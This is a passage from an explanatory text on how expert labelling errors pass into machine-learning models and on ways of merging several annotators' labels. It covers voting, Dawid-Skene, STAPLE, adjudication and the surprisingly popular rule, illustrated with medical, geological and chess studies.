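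Take a group of images that the model cannot tell apart, and suppose readers labelled a share *p* of them "malignant". The average loss on the group is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = p

If readers called 70% of these images malignant, an output of 0.7 gives the lowest loss. Using natural logarithms, that loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9.

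With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output approaches the probability that a reader would call the image malignant. This may differ from the probability that the patient has cancer, because the model is trained on readers' labels rather than the true diagnosis. The same result holds for more than two classes and for soft labels, which give the model the proportion of readers who chose each class.

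### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose careless mistakes flip 30% of the labels at random, whatever the image looks like. Readers then label 70% of the malignant cases and 30% of the benign ones "malignant", so the model's outputs approach 0.7 and 0.3. If anything above 0.5 counts as malignant, the model classifies every case correctly, even though almost a third of its training labels were wrong. Its probabilities are still too close to 0.5, and it needs more data than it would with clean labels because errors can outnumber correct labels in a small group of similar cases. This would happen 16% of the time with five cases, but almost never with 101.

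Suppose 80% of readers mistake a certain harmless growth for cancer, and the growth has a distinctive look. The model's output for it approaches 0.8, so the model classifies every such growth as malignant, even though readers mislabelled only 80% of them. More data makes this error more likely. With ten labelled examples, the share marked "malignant" could easily range from about 55% to 100%. With 1,000, it would probably be between 77% and 83%, which leaves almost no chance that the model will learn the right answer by luck.

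The model learns this mistake only if it can recognise the growth. Suppose readers make the mistake because they know the patient's age, which the model does not receive, and the growth makes up 5% of a group of moles that look identical. If readers label all the other moles correctly as benign, only 4% of the group is labelled malignant, and the model calls the whole group benign. It avoids the readers' mistake because it lacks the information that misled them.

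Real errors often follow visible features. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of outlines that people drew around blood vessels, found that the errors varied with the vessel's orientation, area and brightness. It concludes that such errors are not random, and an image model could learn all three patterns.

In the M-Path skin biopsy data, most readings of the slides that the panel had put in class II were class I. A model trained on those readings would tend to diagnose such slides as class I too, no matter how inconsistent the individual pathologists were.

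### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can deliberately add errors to good labels to see which ones a model learns. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) used 500 heart ultrasound images with outlines of the left ventricle, its muscular wall and the left atrium. In some of the training images, they left part of a structure unlabelled, moved a structure's boundary or labelled it as another structure. Random errors could affect any structure, while systematic errors always affected the same structures in the same way.

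Random labeling errors harmed performance surprisingly little. Systematic errors harmed it more, especially when the outlines were always too small or the muscle was always labeled as the ventricle. Even so, a standard network performed well with systematic errors in up to half of the training images.

That limit fits the derivation. The team chose at random which images to mislabel, so an image's content gave no indication of whether its label was wrong. When fewer than half the labels were wrong, the correct label was still the more common one. Islam and colleagues add that errors usually affect less than 10% of labels in practice. But experts' errors tend to cluster on particular kinds of case, which the experiment did not test. Most labels for a rare growth could therefore be wrong even in a dataset with a low overall error rate.

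The team also tried an automatic repair, which flagged suspicious labels and replaced them with the model's own recent predictions. When 12.5% of the images had outlines that were too small, the repair raised the overlap between the damaged outlines and the originals from 0.52 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. When half the images had this error, the overlap reached only 0.54. With so many bad labels, they probably no longer stood out, and the predictions meant to correct them contained the same error.

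An annotator who makes fewer errors can distort a result more if those errors fall mainly in one group. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which three annotators record harmful side effects, and a statistical model estimates the drug's effect from their records. The true effect was 1.0, but records with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. A more accurate annotator who missed side effects mainly among treated patients produced an estimate of 0.37, which made the drug look much safer than it was. Another, who missed them mainly among untreated patients, produced an estimate of 1.43.

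### How a small bias can grow

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a model can exaggerate its labellers' bias. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

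The researchers then trained the network on other sets of labels to find out why:

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Excess of "more sad" labels | Excess of "more sad" model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

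In the last row, the model classified every array as "more sad". The labels were unrelated to the faces, so the best output for any array was a 0.53 probability of "more sad", which becomes "more sad" when converted to a single answer. A similar process probably explains much of the 15-point bias, because many arrays were hard to judge and a slight lean was enough to put them over the cutoff.

The model trained on the participants' answers was correct for 66% of new arrays, about the same as the participants' 63%, so the change would not have shown up in accuracy alone. These were quick judgements of faces by ordinary people, but the same could happen with any contested label on which readers are nearly evenly split but lean slightly one way.

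A model that has learned a bias from labels can also make labellers more biased. When new participants saw the model's answers after giving their own, their initial answers on later arrays became more biased. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model and 56.3% while working with it. A model trained on these later answers would have learned a larger bias than one trained on their earlier answers.

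### Eleven doctors and eleven models

When a separate model is trained on each expert's labels for the same cases, differences between the models show what each learned from its expert. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) did this with 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Each consultant rated 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six variables such as heart rate, blood pressure and adrenaline dose. The team then ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive care database. Each record came from a patient's last hour in intensive care, and half were from patients who left alive and half from patients who died there.

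The models often disagreed. Kappa between pairs averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. A version of kappa that covers all the models together was 0.267 for patients who died and 0.174 for those discharged alive.

Some of the disagreement came from the doctors' habits. One consultant had rated 10% of the Glasgow cases E, and that consultant's model gave an E to 11.2% of the new records. Another had rated 1.7% of cases E, and that consultant's model did so for 1.5% of the new records. Both models had reproduced their own consultant's ratings well, but the kappa between the two models was only 0.27.

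A majority vote did not solve the problem. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a model on the most common rating for each Glasgow case, then scored it by counting an A as correct for patients who left alive and an E as correct for those who died. The model scored 0.254, or about a quarter of the records right. When the vote included only consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438. They recommend checking whether a model can learn each expert's ratings before combining them.

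That advice needs caution because a model can easily learn a simple but wrong rule from a doctor, while 60 cases may be too few to teach it the details a good doctor responds to. The scoring also penalised moderate ratings, although a doctor could reasonably give a patient a B rating shortly before discharge. When the team used five hours of readings and accepted a wider range of ratings as correct, the selective vote was only slightly better than the full one. In that test, models that reproduced their own consultants' ratings more closely tended to do worse (correlation −0.51).

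All these figures are uncertain because the training set was small, and some of the disagreement may have arisen because the models struggled to learn from so few cases. The similar rates of E ratings are stronger evidence that the models reproduced their consultants' thresholds.

### Novices, students and one geophysicist

CRACKS, the set of North Sea fault labels, makes it possible to compare labellers with different levels of expertise. Prabhushankar and colleagues trained a separate fault detector on the labels of each novice and each practitioner, as they call the graduate students. They also trained one on 815 faults that the geophysicist had marked in 40 sections. They tested every detector on the geophysicist's other 6,821 faults:

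| Training labels | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Novices (average of 26 detectors) | 0.219 |
| Practitioners (average of 8 detectors) | 0.278 |
| Novices and practitioners combined | 0.354 |
| Geophysicist | 0.425 |
| Novices and practitioners combined, then geophysicist | 0.457 |
| Novices, then geophysicist | 0.460 |
| Practitioners, then geophysicist | 0.466 |

(The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the geophysicist's box closely enough.)

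Combining the less experienced labellers' labels worked better than using one labeller's, as it should if some of their errors were random. But the combined labels on 400 sections still produced a lower score than the geophysicist's labels on 40. The novices and students seem to have differed from the geophysicist in ways that combining their labels did not remove.

The detectors trained first on the cheaper labels and then on the geophysicist's performed best. This may be partly because they had already trained on the test images, though with other people's labels, while the detector trained only on the geophysicist's 40 sections had not. The comparison therefore does not show how much the cheaper labels would help on a new survey.

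All the scores measure agreement with one person, the geophysicist, so they cannot be used to find that person's errors. The geophysicist labelled repeated sections more consistently than the other labellers did, which suggests fewer slips.

The geophysicist also marked 6,089 of the 6,821 faults in the test set (89%) as uncertain, so a detector's score depends mostly on whether it reproduces labels that one expert was unsure of.

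### How fault detectors take on a drawing style

A later study from the same research group, *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models* (Quesada, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), looked at the shape of the faults that models draw. It compared more than 200 combinations of models, datasets and training methods. It used the CRACKS dataset, computer-generated images from FaultSeg3D, and expert labels from the Thebe gas field off north-western Australia.

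The faults in the Thebe labels are long and continuous, while those in CRACKS are short and jagged. The team trained models on Thebe, gave some of them further training on another dataset, and tested them all on Thebe:

| Training | Length of predicted faults, relative to the expert labels | Similarity of direction (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Thebe only | 1.65 | 0.91 |
| Thebe, then CRACKS | 0.56 | 0.76 |
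| Thebe, then FaultSeg3D | 0.70 | 0.66 |

After training on CRACKS, the models drew faults that were shorter and more broken on the same Australian images. Training on a new set of labels could also displace what a model had learned before. One model's overlap with the CRACKS labels fell from 0.34 to 0.12 after further training on Thebe.

The datasets differ in geology and image contrast as well as in who labelled them, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of an interpreter's style. Quesada and colleagues did remove one difference in style before training. The human interpreters had drawn thicker lines than those in the computer-generated labels, so the team thinned the human-drawn lines to a standard width. Otherwise, models could have received higher overlap scores on the thick lines without locating the faults more precisely.

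Even the models trained only on Thebe drew 65% more fault length than the experts had. Some of the extra faults may be real ones that the experts left unmarked. According to *Modeling Fault Label Uncertainty in 3D Seismic Volumes for Machine Learning Workflows* (Mustafa, Rastegar and AlRegib, 2023), the Thebe interpreters marked only faults above a certain size and within a certain range of depths, and missed others.

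Ordinary training treats every unmarked part of the image as "no fault", so the model learns to ignore faults like those the interpreter overlooked or deliberately left out. Mustafa and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by giving less weight to areas far from any marked fault, where the interpreter may not have looked carefully. In their example images, the model marks faults that the interpreter did not, but it is hard to tell how many are real without independent ground truth.

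### When a model does better than its labellers

A model can outperform every person it learned from if those people make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (2024) demonstrates this with models trained on records of chess games. Each player makes bad moves, but usually not the same ones, so always picking the model's most probable move works like a majority vote and is often better than an individual player's choice. This helped only when the games came from varied players. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the condition more strictly, that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated.

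*Deep aerenchyma* trained a model on several experts' outlines of air spaces in rice roots. In an independent audit, the model's outlines were at least as consistent as those of individual experts, but they could still repeat a mistake that all the experts made.

Instructing labellers to ignore their own feelings may not prevent shared bias. *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* describes annotators who were supposed to judge the emotion in a text regardless of how they felt about its subject. The model trained on their labels still gave politically biased ratings. Removing the training texts that mentioned political figures significantly reduced the bias, which is good evidence that the labels caused it.

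Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account of which errors a model inherits. For a simple class of models, the average squared error after training is

R = A + ‖Pe‖²

where *A* is the error the model would make even with perfect labels, *e* is the labellers' combined error, and *P* keeps only the part of it that the model can represent. The model filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of labellers have the same average squared error of 5, but the model's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The most accurate labellers are therefore not always the best ones to train on. The proof covers linear models, and large neural networks can represent many more patterns, including many more kinds of human error.

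Li and Cai also prove that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the labellers share. If three interpreters put a layer at 2,090, 2,100 and 2,110 metres, they could be right on average or all be about 100 metres too deep, and their answers would be the same either way. Telling the two cases apart requires at least a few answers known to be correct.

### What the labels leave out

Expert labels record a conclusion but little of the work behind it. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied how this affected a large American hospital deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. For 11 months in 2019, they observed meetings and interviewed the radiologists in charge of the decisions. All five tools had impressive published results, including an AUC of 0.989 for one that estimates a child's bone age, but they all did worse than expected when the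 hospital tried them.

| Tool | Labels behind the published results | Standard in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | Outlines by four experts, checked by a specialist | One senior specialist |
| Chest X-ray triage | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammography | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
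| Breast ultrasound | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist |

For the first three tools, the hospital was partly measuring whether its own experts agreed with the experts who had supplied the original labels. One manager wondered whether the hospital's radiologists had learned a different standard for bone age. If so, a model that had perfectly learned the standard in its training labels would still score lower when judged by the hospital's. The hospital also changed one of the chest tool's labels to count an enlarged heart as normal when sorting urgent cases.

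The breast tools had the opposite problem. Their published results rested on better evidence than a radiologist's opinion, but the hospital scored them mostly against a radiologist's opinion. If a tool correctly disagreed with the radiologist, the trial would have counted that as an error. Lebovitz and colleagues do not report the trial scores, and different patients or scanners could also have lowered them, so we cannot tell how much of the disappointing performance came from the labels.

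In the published study of the mammography tool, the readers worked without each woman's earlier mammograms so that they had the same information as the AI. One manager called this "not even close to real practice", because radiologists routinely compare new images with old ones to see what has changed. The managers also complained that the ultrasound tool used two cropped images and ignored important facts about the patient.

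Letting the labellers see the earlier images would improve the labels, but the model would also need those images to learn to make the comparison. Suppose 100 women have similar-looking shadows on their current mammograms. The radiologist labels 80 of the shadows harmless because they have not changed for years, and labels the 20 new ones suspicious. A model that receives only the current images will output a probability of about 0.2 that the shadow is suspicious for all 100 women.

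## Combining several expert opinions into one label

Training software usually needs one label per case, so a project that has several experts read the same image must combine their opinions, a step called aggregation. The result is usually a hard label, which assigns the case to a single class. The simplest way to get one is to count the experts' votes.

### When a majority beats its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than the people in it. Each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters must make their mistakes independently. Suppose nine readers each label 70% of cases correctly. The majority is right whenever five or more of them are. Adding up the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right gives

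0.172 + 0.267 + 0.267 + 0.156 + 0.040 ≈ 0.90

So readers who are each wrong on 30% of cases produce labels that are wrong on only 10%.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula for how fast this improves. If each of *n* independent readers is right with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, the majority is right with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

This guarantee is loose for small panels (51% for the nine readers above), but it approaches 100% as the panel grows. If *p* is below one half, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

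An average accuracy of 70% does not tell us which side of one half the readers are on for a particular case. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the cases and 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those cases contain a harmless growth that looks like cancer. Individual accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, but the majority does much worse than before:

| Number of readers | Majority correct, all cases equally hard | Majority correct, one fifth of cases misleading |
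|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The larger panels get almost all the ordinary cases right but almost all the misleading ones wrong, because voting removes random error and makes shared error more consistent. On a misleading case, a single reader has a 30% chance of being right, while a majority of nine has only a 10% chance.

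When there are more than two possible answers, a project can use plurality voting, which takes the most common answer as the label even if it has less than half the votes. For the 2007 seismic image, this gives thrusting, although the correct answer is inversion. A small panel might have picked inversion by luck, but adding more experts would have made thrusting more likely to win.

### How much a correlated panel is worth

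The effective panel size is the number of independent readers whose average vote would be as stable as that of the actual panel. If *r* is the correlation between any two readers' votes, the variance of the average of *n* votes is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent readers, so

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the example, *r* is the correlation between two readers' scores, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The scores vary together because both readers do well on ordinary cases and badly on misleading ones. Their covariance is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The variance of one reader's scores is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so *r* is 0.04 / 0.21, or about 0.19.

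Nine such readers are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 5.0. As *n* grows, the effective size approaches 1/r, so no panel of these readers is equivalent to more than about five independent ones.

Correlations between real readers can be much higher. In the English breast screening figures, a single radiologist missed 21.8% of cancers, and both members of a pair missed 17%. That implies a correlation of about 0.72 between two radiologists' readings of women with cancer, so even a very large panel would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent radiologists.

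Effective size measures how much a panel's vote would vary by chance, not how often the majority is right. If readers were right 55% of the time on the difficult fifth of cases, instead of 30%, their errors would still be correlated. But a panel of 1,001 would get nearly every case right, because more than half the readers would tend to be right even on the difficult ones. Aksu proves more generally that shared causes of error leave a minimum error rate, which more votes cannot remove, only if those causes can push readers' accuracy below one half.

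### Weighting readers by their estimated errors

A simple vote gives careless readers as much influence as careful ones. Suppose two of five independent readers are right 95% of the time and the other three 60% of the time. The majority is right in 91% of cases, which is worse than using either careful reader alone. Weighting each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the reader's accuracy, gives a careful reader's vote a weight of 2.94 and a careless reader's 0.41. Two careful readers who agree then outvote the other three, so the careless readers affect the label only when the careful ones disagree. The combined label is right in 96% of cases.

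The difficulty is that working out the readers' accuracy seems to require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene published a way around this in 1979, using anaesthetists who had disagreed about patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic as their example. As Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, summarise it, the method estimates the hidden true labels and each reader's error rates together. It works like this:

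1. Guess the true answer for every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and draw up an error table for each reader. The table records how often the reader answers "malignant" when the case is malignant, how often when it is benign, and so on. Also count how common each class is.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each answer for every case. The probability of "malignant" is proportional to the share of malignant cases, multiplied by each reader's chance of giving the answer they gave if the case is malignant.
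4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the results stop changing.

The error tables give the method more information than a single accuracy figure would. If a cautious pathologist often calls benign moles melanoma but almost never misses a real melanoma, that pathologist's "benign" is strong evidence and their "malignant" is weak evidence. The method can weigh the two labels accordingly, even if nobody knows the correct diagnosis for any of the moles.

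However, it assumes that once we know the true answer, one reader's mistake tells us nothing about another's. The three pathologists from the kappa example show what happens when this is false. Two of them, A and B, mistake 20 harmless growths for cancer, while C is always right:

| Slides | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cancers | Malignant | Malignant | Malignant |
| 20 harmless look-alikes | Malignant | Malignant | Benign |
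| 50 other harmless growths | Benign | Benign | Benign |

The majority vote in step 1 labels 50 slides malignant. In step 2, A and B therefore appear perfect, while C appears to have missed 20 of 50 cancers. In step 3, the weight for "malignant" on a look-alike is 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. The weight for "benign" is 0.5 × 0 × 0 × 1 = 0, because by the step 2 estimates A and B never call a benign slide malignant. The look-alikes stay labeled malignant, now with probability 1, and the calculation stops.

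C is the only reader who made no mistakes, yet ends up with the worst record. If only B and C read a later slide, and B calls it malignant while C calls it benign, the method will label it malignant.

A different starting guess would not necessarily help, because the wrong answer fits the model's assumption of independent errors better than the right one. If C is right, A and B each misread the same 20 of 70 benign slides. Two readers who made errors independently at that rate would both misread the same slide only about six times. Under the model, the most likely explanation is therefore that the slides really were malignant.

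Newer methods also estimate how hard each case is. In *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), 933 medical crowd workers checked a public collection of 16,577 skin photographs for wrong diagnoses and other faults. The team used a model based on item-response theory to combine the workers' almost 500,000 yes-or-no answers. Exam designers use this theory to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. The combined answers marked 32% of the diagnoses as clearly wrong, and experts reviewed a sample.

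Estimating difficulty helps the model distinguish a poor worker from a good one who received hard photographs. It helps less when most workers make the same mistake. The workers received immediate feedback on a few hundred test photographs, and three dermatologists had set the answers for the task of spotting wrong diagnoses. The feedback probably screened out careless workers, but it could also have taught hundreds of people the three dermatologists' habits.

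### Merging outlines with STAPLE

STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation) adapts Dawid and Skene's approach to images, where readers outline a tumour instead of choosing a single answer. It treats every pixel as a separate case. It estimates each reader's sensitivity (the share of the true tumour that the reader marked) and specificity (the share of the surrounding area that the reader left unmarked). It then uses these figures to calculate the probability that each pixel belongs to the tumour, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a set of European recommendations for measuring tumours on scans, describes STAPLE as widely used.

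Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same structure, so many versions also favour results without stray dots and holes. A project must then choose the minimum probability at which a pixel counts as tumour. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites*, which merged experts' and non-experts' outlines separately, used a threshold of 0.95.

STAPLE can also treat a lone dissenter as wrong when they are right. If two radiologists stop at the visible edge of a tumour and a third correctly includes a faint margin, the third may appear to have marked healthy tissue. With only two readers, it is hard to tell who is wrong, because the larger outline may include too much or the smaller one too little. *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* used STAPLE to merge two radiologists' marks on chest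 X-rays, then scored both the models and the radiologists against the result.

In *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016) compared STAPLE with other ways of merging outlines on everyday photographs, aerial images of cracks in the ground, satellite images of landslides, and medical images of blood vessels. People agreed very little on thin, line-like features, which suggests that several interpreters' fault lines may be hard to merge.

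Keeping only the pixels that enough people had marked favoured the obvious features. Detection software then scored too well, because the reference left out the features it was likely to miss. Another merging method, STAPLE, gave scores closer to the average of the software's scores against each person's labels, but it became less reliable when there were few annotators or they differed widely. The choice of merging method could also change which software scored best.

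One of the methods tested takes a vote after removing people whose marks are unusually far from everyone else's. This is sensible if the outlier was careless, but it would also remove pathologist C.

Lampert and colleagues also describe how to calculate the lowest error rate that a set of marks could have. If five interpreters split three to two on whether a pixel belongs to a fault, at least two of them are wrong. Averaging the minority's share over the whole image gives the minimum error rate. The method's inventor suggested that this rate should not exceed 10%. When everyone agrees, the minimum is zero, but the true error rate could still be anything up to 100%.

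### Settling disputes by discussion

Adjudication settles a disputed label through discussion or a further expert's decision. Unlike a voting formula, it allows a dissenter to show colleagues what they have missed. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared adjudication with majority voting on photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs for damage caused by diabetes, on a five-point scale from none to most advanced. They first worked independently, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they all agreed.

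| Grades compared with the final consensus | Share of moderate or worse cases detected |
|---|---|
| Individual specialists | 74.4–82.1% |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% |
| Consensus after discussion | 100% (by definition) |

The majority vote missed 11.9% of the cases that the specialists eventually agreed were moderate or worse. False alarms were rare before the specialists discussed the cases, and discussion raised grades more often than it lowered them. A likely reason is that the signs are tiny, and once one specialist points to a real bleed, the other two can check it for themselves.

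Three ordinary eye doctors also graded the photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 cases where their majority differed from the consensus. In 36% of these, the majority had missed microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels that are often the earliest sign of damage. Another 20% involved flaws in the image, such as marks from dust on the lens, which can look like disease. The same dust marks many photographs, so it can cause a shared error. The specialists found that discussion was critical for correcting such mistakes.

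Other disputes arose because the grading scale's written definitions did not settle whether some photographs with many bleeds were moderate or severe. The three specialists agreed on more precise rules as they went along. This made their labels more consistent, but another panel might have drawn the line elsewhere. Afterwards, all three said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

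The 88.1% figure may overstate how well the majority vote performed. The specialists discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so nobody would have noticed if all three had given the same grade and it was too low. The consensus was also still an opinion, and Krause and colleagues did not test whether it predicted which patients would lose their sight.

The choice of reference affected which improvements in a model were visible. When the team gave the model sharper images, its AUC for detecting mild or worse damage rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus but barely changed against the majority vote. In the smallest images, a microaneurysm took up one pixel or less. Finding microaneurysms would probably have done little to raise the model's score against a reference that had missed many of them.

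Adjudication is slow, but a project does not have to use it for every label. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million photographs without adjudicated labels, and used 3,737 photographs with adjudicated labels to choose its settings.

### When a geological panel reaches consensus

Discussion works less well when nobody can point to decisive evidence. In a 2010 experiment, Polson and Curtis asked experts to estimate the probability that key features existed in an underground reservoir, then tracked how the experts revised their estimates during discussion. Bond describes the result as herding, in which a group converges on the view of an influential person.

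Suppose four geologists put the probability that a fault exists at 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, an average of 45%. The geologist who said 90% is the most senior, and during the discussion the other three each move halfway towards that estimate. The estimates are now 55%, 60%, 65% and 90%, and the average is 67.5%. The group has become more confident that the fault exists, and its members seem to agree more, but nobody has seen any new evidence.

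A junior geologist may have good reason to defer to a senior one, who may know of similar faults elsewhere. Baddeley, Curtis and Wood note in *An introduction to prior information derived from probabilistic judgements* that geologists often have to form opinions from very little data, and that established experts' views influence other people's judgements. When data are scarce, a colleague's reputation can easily become the most persuasive information available. We can't tell from the final consensus whether people changed their minds because of an argument or because of who made it.

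Experts can be asked how uncertain they are, but Randle, Bond and colleagues judged such estimates less suitable than direct measurements of error. Those measurements came from comparing interpretations with boreholes that the interpreters had not used.

A project can limit herding by recording every expert's answer before the discussion and asking for the reason behind each change. If experts changed their answers because someone noticed a layer that did not line up, a later reader can check that layer. If the record shows only that everyone moved towards one person's answer, the agreement deserves no more weight than that person's opinion.

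### When adjudicators disagree

Projects often treat adjudication as final and do it only once per case. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this practice on chatbots' answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first marked factual errors in each section of the answers. The language model GPT-5 then searched the same sections for errors. Adjudicators reviewed 834 sections where someone had disagreed or there was another reason to suspect an error. Some adjudicators were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers who looked for published evidence.

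The first readers missed many errors. In about 70% of comparisons between a first reader and a medical adjudicator, the adjudicator found an error and the reader found none. The reverse happened in fewer than 3%. The sections were included because they looked suspicious, so these figures do not apply to chatbot answers in general.

Two medical experts independently adjudicated 114 sections. They agreed on 81%, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, was only 0.05. About 89% of all their verdicts were "error", so two people giving that verdict at the same rate would agree on roughly 80% of sections by chance. Medical experts disagreed with fact-checkers on 27% of sections. Cecil and Freedman therefore advise against treating a single adjudicator's decision as the truth.

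Their selection of cases also exposed a gap in ordinary adjudication, which reviews only disputes among a project's own readers and never the cases on which they agree. Of the 834 sections, 389 were in the pool only because GPT-5 had flagged a possible error. Neither the readers nor GPT-5 had reported an error in another 35, which were included only because the team had tried to plant one in the chatbot's answer.

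### Asking readers to predict their colleagues' answers

Sometimes a minority is right and knows that most people will get the answer wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this knowledge to correct the vote by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that receives more votes than people predicted on average.

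Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them also expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

The same could happen with a misleading biopsy. Suppose 60 of 100 pathologists call a growth malignant and expect 90% of their colleagues to do the same. The other 40 recognise it as a harmless look-alike that is often mistaken for cancer, and expect 75% to call it malignant. The average prediction for "malignant" is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%. The actual vote is 60%, so the rule gives the label "benign".

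The rule can also keep the majority's answer. Suppose the 40 have no special knowledge and expect 30% of colleagues to say "malignant", while the 60 expect 70%. The average prediction is now 54%. The actual vote of 60% is higher, so the label is "malignant".

Asking people how confident they are would not reliably do the same. On the Philadelphia question, people who answered wrongly were about as confident as those who answered correctly. Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions with different correct answers can produce exactly the same votes and confidence ratings, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can always find the right answer.

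They tested the rule on 490 questions, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. In one test, 25 dermatologists with an average of 10.5 years' experience judged photographs of skin growths. There were 80 growths, and biopsies had already shown which were malignant. Each dermatologist saw 60 of the photographs, said whether each growth was benign or malignant, and predicted how other dermatologists' opinions would divide.

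The surprisingly popular diagnosis matched the biopsies better than the majority diagnosis did, with the highest kappa of any method tested. Only 12 or 13 dermatologists completed each version of the survey, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, studies with 50 questions and 30 people showed a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time.

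A test on the prices of paintings shows how a majority vote can amplify a reasonable assumption. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to put an unfamiliar one above that price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Each professional had allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted that shared knowledge once per person. Pathologists who all know that melanoma is rare could miss an unusual one in the same way. In the art test, the surprisingly popular rule corrected the bias by lowering the share of votes needed to label a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

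The rule requires an extra question for every case and readers who have a reasonable idea of how their colleagues think. Its mathematical guarantee also assumes that each reader's private evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. Above all, some readers must have the right information. If every pathologist has learned the same mistaken threshold, the vote will not surprise anyone. The rule is guaranteed only to find the best answer given the group's evidence, and that answer can still be wrong.

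### Separating quality from a shared bias

Other methods use the pattern of scores across many cases to detect shared error. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) designed one, CARE, for panels of language models that grade text. These graders may all favour long answers, for example, so their agreement can reflect length as well as quality. CARE treats each score as the result of hidden influences, one of them true quality and the rest shared biases.

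In the simplest version, the calculation starts from a matrix Θ, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the graders' scores. It shows which graders' scores remain linked after allowing for everyone else's. CARE splits it into two parts:

Θ = S − L

*S* contains direct links between particular graders, such as two versions of the same model, and is mostly zeros. *L* represents the few hidden influences that affect many graders at once. The main directions in *L* show how strongly each influence affects each grader. CARE treats the strongest influence as quality and weights each grader based on how strongly quality affects it.

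CARE can separate the influences on the scores mathematically, but identifying which one is quality requires assuming that quality affects the scores more strongly, and across more graders, than any bias does. If answer length affected every grader more than quality did, CARE would score longer answers higher. To guard against this, a project can have people rate a small set of examples and choose the influence that best matches their ratings, though this reintroduces the errors those people share.

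The proof for this version also requires quality and bias to be independent and to affect the graders in different patterns. If long answers are better on average, quality is harder to separate from a bias toward long answers. On 12 public datasets, CARE reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of merging scores.

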